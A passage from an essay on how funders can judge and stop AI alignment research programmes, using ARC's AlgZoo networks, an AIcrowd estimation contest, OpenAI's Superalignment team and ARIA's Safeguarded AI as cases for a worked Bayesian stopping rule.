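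The forecast about discovering failure implies that a year without bad news would be mildly encouraging, provided ARC would announce any bad news. Suppose "significant" means 40%. Since ARC has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that it will discover this within a year is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If the year passes without such a discovery, the chance of success rises from 10% to 0.10/0.64, or about 16%.

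Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gave no such calculation for his red flag about the search for structure in trained networks. "Continued failure" could mean six months or six years, and researchers could always replace a toy example that proved too hard with a new one.

In the comments under Christiano's post, ARC gives a clearer condition: it is prepared to abandon a method if the compute needed to explain a network grows faster than the compute needed to train it. Suppose explaining a small network takes as much compute as training it, but a network that takes 1,000 times as much compute to train takes a million times as much to explain. The method would look fine on the small network and be useless on the large one. Researchers can detect this by testing networks of a few sizes, long before they reach the ones that matter.

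### AlgZoo as a milestone

The 432-parameter network comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described on 26 January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three of them closely.

| Parameters | Length of the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
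|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, ARC used the weights to work out where the network switches from one answer to the other. The switch should happen where the two numbers are equal, but it is very slightly off, and the size of the gap gives the error rate. This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The analysis goes through every region in which the network behaves like a linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the approach does not work for the largest of the three networks.

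ARC did learn that five of that network's 16 hidden neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest excluding one recent number. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

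The test for success is strict enough to exclude this kind of partial understanding. A sampler that runs the network 1,000 times will typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do as well with the same amount of computation, on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, because an estimate for a single network could be right by chance.

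In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader has already claimed success, presenting an AI-written summary that reported an accuracy of 0.953019, which matches the sampled value to six digits. The claim does not yet meet the test, because the code was private and the summary did not compare the method's compute use with that of sampling or report its average error on noisy copies. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk given on 31 August, still described matching sampling on such networks as "surprisingly difficult".

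ARC has supplied the hardest part of a good milestone, a test that outsiders can run. ARC could turn the test into a commitment by announcing, for example, that it sees a 40% chance of success by the end of 2027, and that if it hasn't succeeded by then, three outside researchers will review the plan before it hires anyone else.

### A contest whose rules changed

ARC also set up a public test of its work on random networks. With AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, it invited anyone to write a program that estimates the average activity of a network's final layer within a fixed computing budget. The organisers expected the best possible programs to be mechanistic, but also allowed sampling. They planned to decide the prizes by running each team's final program on networks that nobody had seen.

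In the first phase, the most successful programs tended to be variations on sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment in ARC's paper | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
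| First phase | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Second phase | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio in the last column. If the method tracks statistics up to order K, the squared error should be at most a constant times the ratio to the power K. For K = 2, moving from 1/64 to 1/8 multiplies that limit by 64. The second phase therefore returned to the ratio at which ARC had already beaten sampling, although AIcrowd still expected the 16 layers to be challenging.

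This was a sensible change for a contest meant to improve one family of methods. But a forecaster who had asked in May whether mechanistic methods would win should score the two phases separately. The first phase is evidence that depth is still a serious weakness of these methods. A win in the second would show that they can beat sampling on networks chosen partly to suit them. The organisers also moved the final deadline from 19 September to 17 October.

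### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to do the remaining research.

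This forecast set a date of July 2027. OpenAI wrote that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved, but did not say how many people would have to agree or what the team should have achieved after one or two years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety.

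The end of OpenAI's team after ten months is almost no evidence about how hard the problem is. Even if the team had a 50% chance of succeeding within four years, a constant hazard rate would have given it only a 13% chance in the first ten months. The deadline also could not protect the work from a loss of support. A promise about resources is much easier to check than a promise about results. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, outsiders could have given less weight to a lack of results when that share was low, as they should for any team that can't work at full strength.

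The aim itself can still be scored in 2027, and the outlook is poor. Christiano said on 16 November, in an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so he is not a detached observer.

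### Public money in stages

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, divided its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. The programme originally aimed to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and prove that they met a safety specification. For the machine learning part, ARIA planned to pay for the development of proposals first and then give one organisation £18 million.

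As general-purpose AI improved, ARIA later dropped that large award and put more of the programme's effort into the mathematical tools. Because it had not committed all the money at the start, it could change one part of the plan without ending the rest.

Funding a project in stages can make it worth starting. Suppose a project costs £20 million and has a 30% chance of producing something worth £50 million. Its expected benefit is £15 million, so a funder who had to pay everything at once should refuse. But if the first £2 million would reveal whether the project can work, the funder would pay the other £18 million only 30% of the time. The expected cost would then be 2 + 0.3 × 18, or £7.4 million, which is less than the expected benefit, so the project would clearly be worth starting.

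That calculation assumes that the first stage gives a reliable answer and that the funder will act on it. The first assumption is often wrong for theoretical research, because two years of work may leave everyone as unsure as before. ARIA's experience also suggests that a review should cover changes outside the programme, because a project can meet all its milestones and still lose its purpose if somebody else builds a better tool.

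### Deriving a stopping rule

When a programme has been silent for years and no milestone has settled the matter, a funder can compare the cost of continuing with the expected benefit. Let p be the chance that the programme is live, r the yearly rate at which a live programme produces results, V the value of a result and c the yearly cost. Over a short time dt, the funder pays c·dt and has a chance p·r·dt of getting V. Continuing is therefore worthwhile while

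p·r·V > c

The programme should stop when p falls to c/(r·V).

For the invented programme, r is 0.5 a year. Let c be 1 and V be 10, so that a result is worth ten years of costs. The threshold is then 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The programme starts with a 0.8 chance of being live, or odds of 4 to 1, so the odds have to fall by a factor of 16. Each year without a result multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5), so this takes ln(16)/0.5, or about 5.5 years.

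| Silent years | Chance that the programme is live | Expected benefit per year (p·r·V) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 20% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 11% | 0.5 | 1 |

A funder who pays a full year in advance should stop slightly earlier, after five years. The chance of at least one result in the sixth year is 0.25 × 0.39, or just under 10%, so the expected benefit is a little less than the cost.

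The value of a theorem, V, is very hard to estimate, but the stopping date is not very sensitive to it. Doubling V to 20 moves the date from 5.5 years to 7.2, and halving it moves the date to 3.6. If AI raises the rate r to 0.75, the programme reaches the stopping threshold sooner, after 4.3 years. Each year of work is then worth more, which lowers the threshold to 0.13, but a lack of results also becomes stronger evidence of stalling.

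The yearly cost of a research project should include what its people and money could achieve elsewhere. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If another project with similar resources could lower it to 19.2%, a funder with money for only one should choose that project, even if ARC is making progress.

A deadline affects the rule mainly by reducing V. According to Patel, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. Suppose a theorem takes two years to put into practice and is worthless if such AI comes first. If the chance stays at one in three every year, the theorem has a 44% chance of being ready in time, and V falls from 10 to 4.4. The threshold rises to 0.45, which the programme reaches after 3.2 years.

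### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the value of the result itself, but a result also shows that the programme is live. For the invented programme, each further year of work would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. If the funder expects two such years after a breakthrough, the first result is worth 18 instead of 10. The threshold falls to 0.11, and the funder should wait nearly seven years.

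**By-products** also justify more patience. A programme may train researchers or produce useful tools even if it never reaches its goal. If these by-products are worth 0.3 a year, the net cost falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.14, and the stopping point moves to 6.4 years. Such benefits are easy to exaggerate when the main goal looks less and less likely to be reached. For example, Hilton reports that ARC's method sometimes gives useful estimates for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computing effort, but adds that the methods must handle trained networks before they have any practical use. A funder should write down the expected by-products at the start and count only those that cheaper work would not produce.

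**The cost of restarting** matters because theorists who leave may not come back, and new ones need time to learn the subject. Suppose the chance that the invented programme is live has fallen to 18%, so continuing for another year would lose 0.1 on average. Suppose also that each year there is a 15% chance that an outside discovery makes the programme worth reviving, and that rebuilding the team would cost 2. Stopping now would have an expected cost of 0.3 (15% of 2), which is more than the 0.1 lost by continuing, so it is better to continue. Once the chance falls below 14%, the yearly loss exceeds 0.3 and the funder should stop. Paying one researcher to maintain the team's knowledge may be better than either choice. Money already spent on the programme should not affect the decision.

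**Easy milestones** can keep a stalled programme going. Researchers usually know which of their next steps are nearly finished, and they have good reason to propose those as tests. In the example below, before each test, there is a 50% chance that the programme is live.

| Milestone | Live programme passes | Stalled programme passes | Chance of being live after a pass | Chance of being live after a miss |
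|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the forecast. Even three passes in a row would raise the chance only to 63%, assuming the tests were independent. Passing the hard test changes the forecast much more, but one miss is not enough reason to stop the hypothetical programme, because half of all live programmes would miss it. The funder would need to see several misses, or a longer period without results, before stopping.

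Before agreeing to a milestone, the funder can ask the researchers how likely they would be to reach it if their central idea were wrong. If they answer "quite likely", the milestone measures effort more than progress. ARC succeeded on random networks, but by this standard they were an easier test than the 432-parameter network, because success did not require finding any structure created by training.
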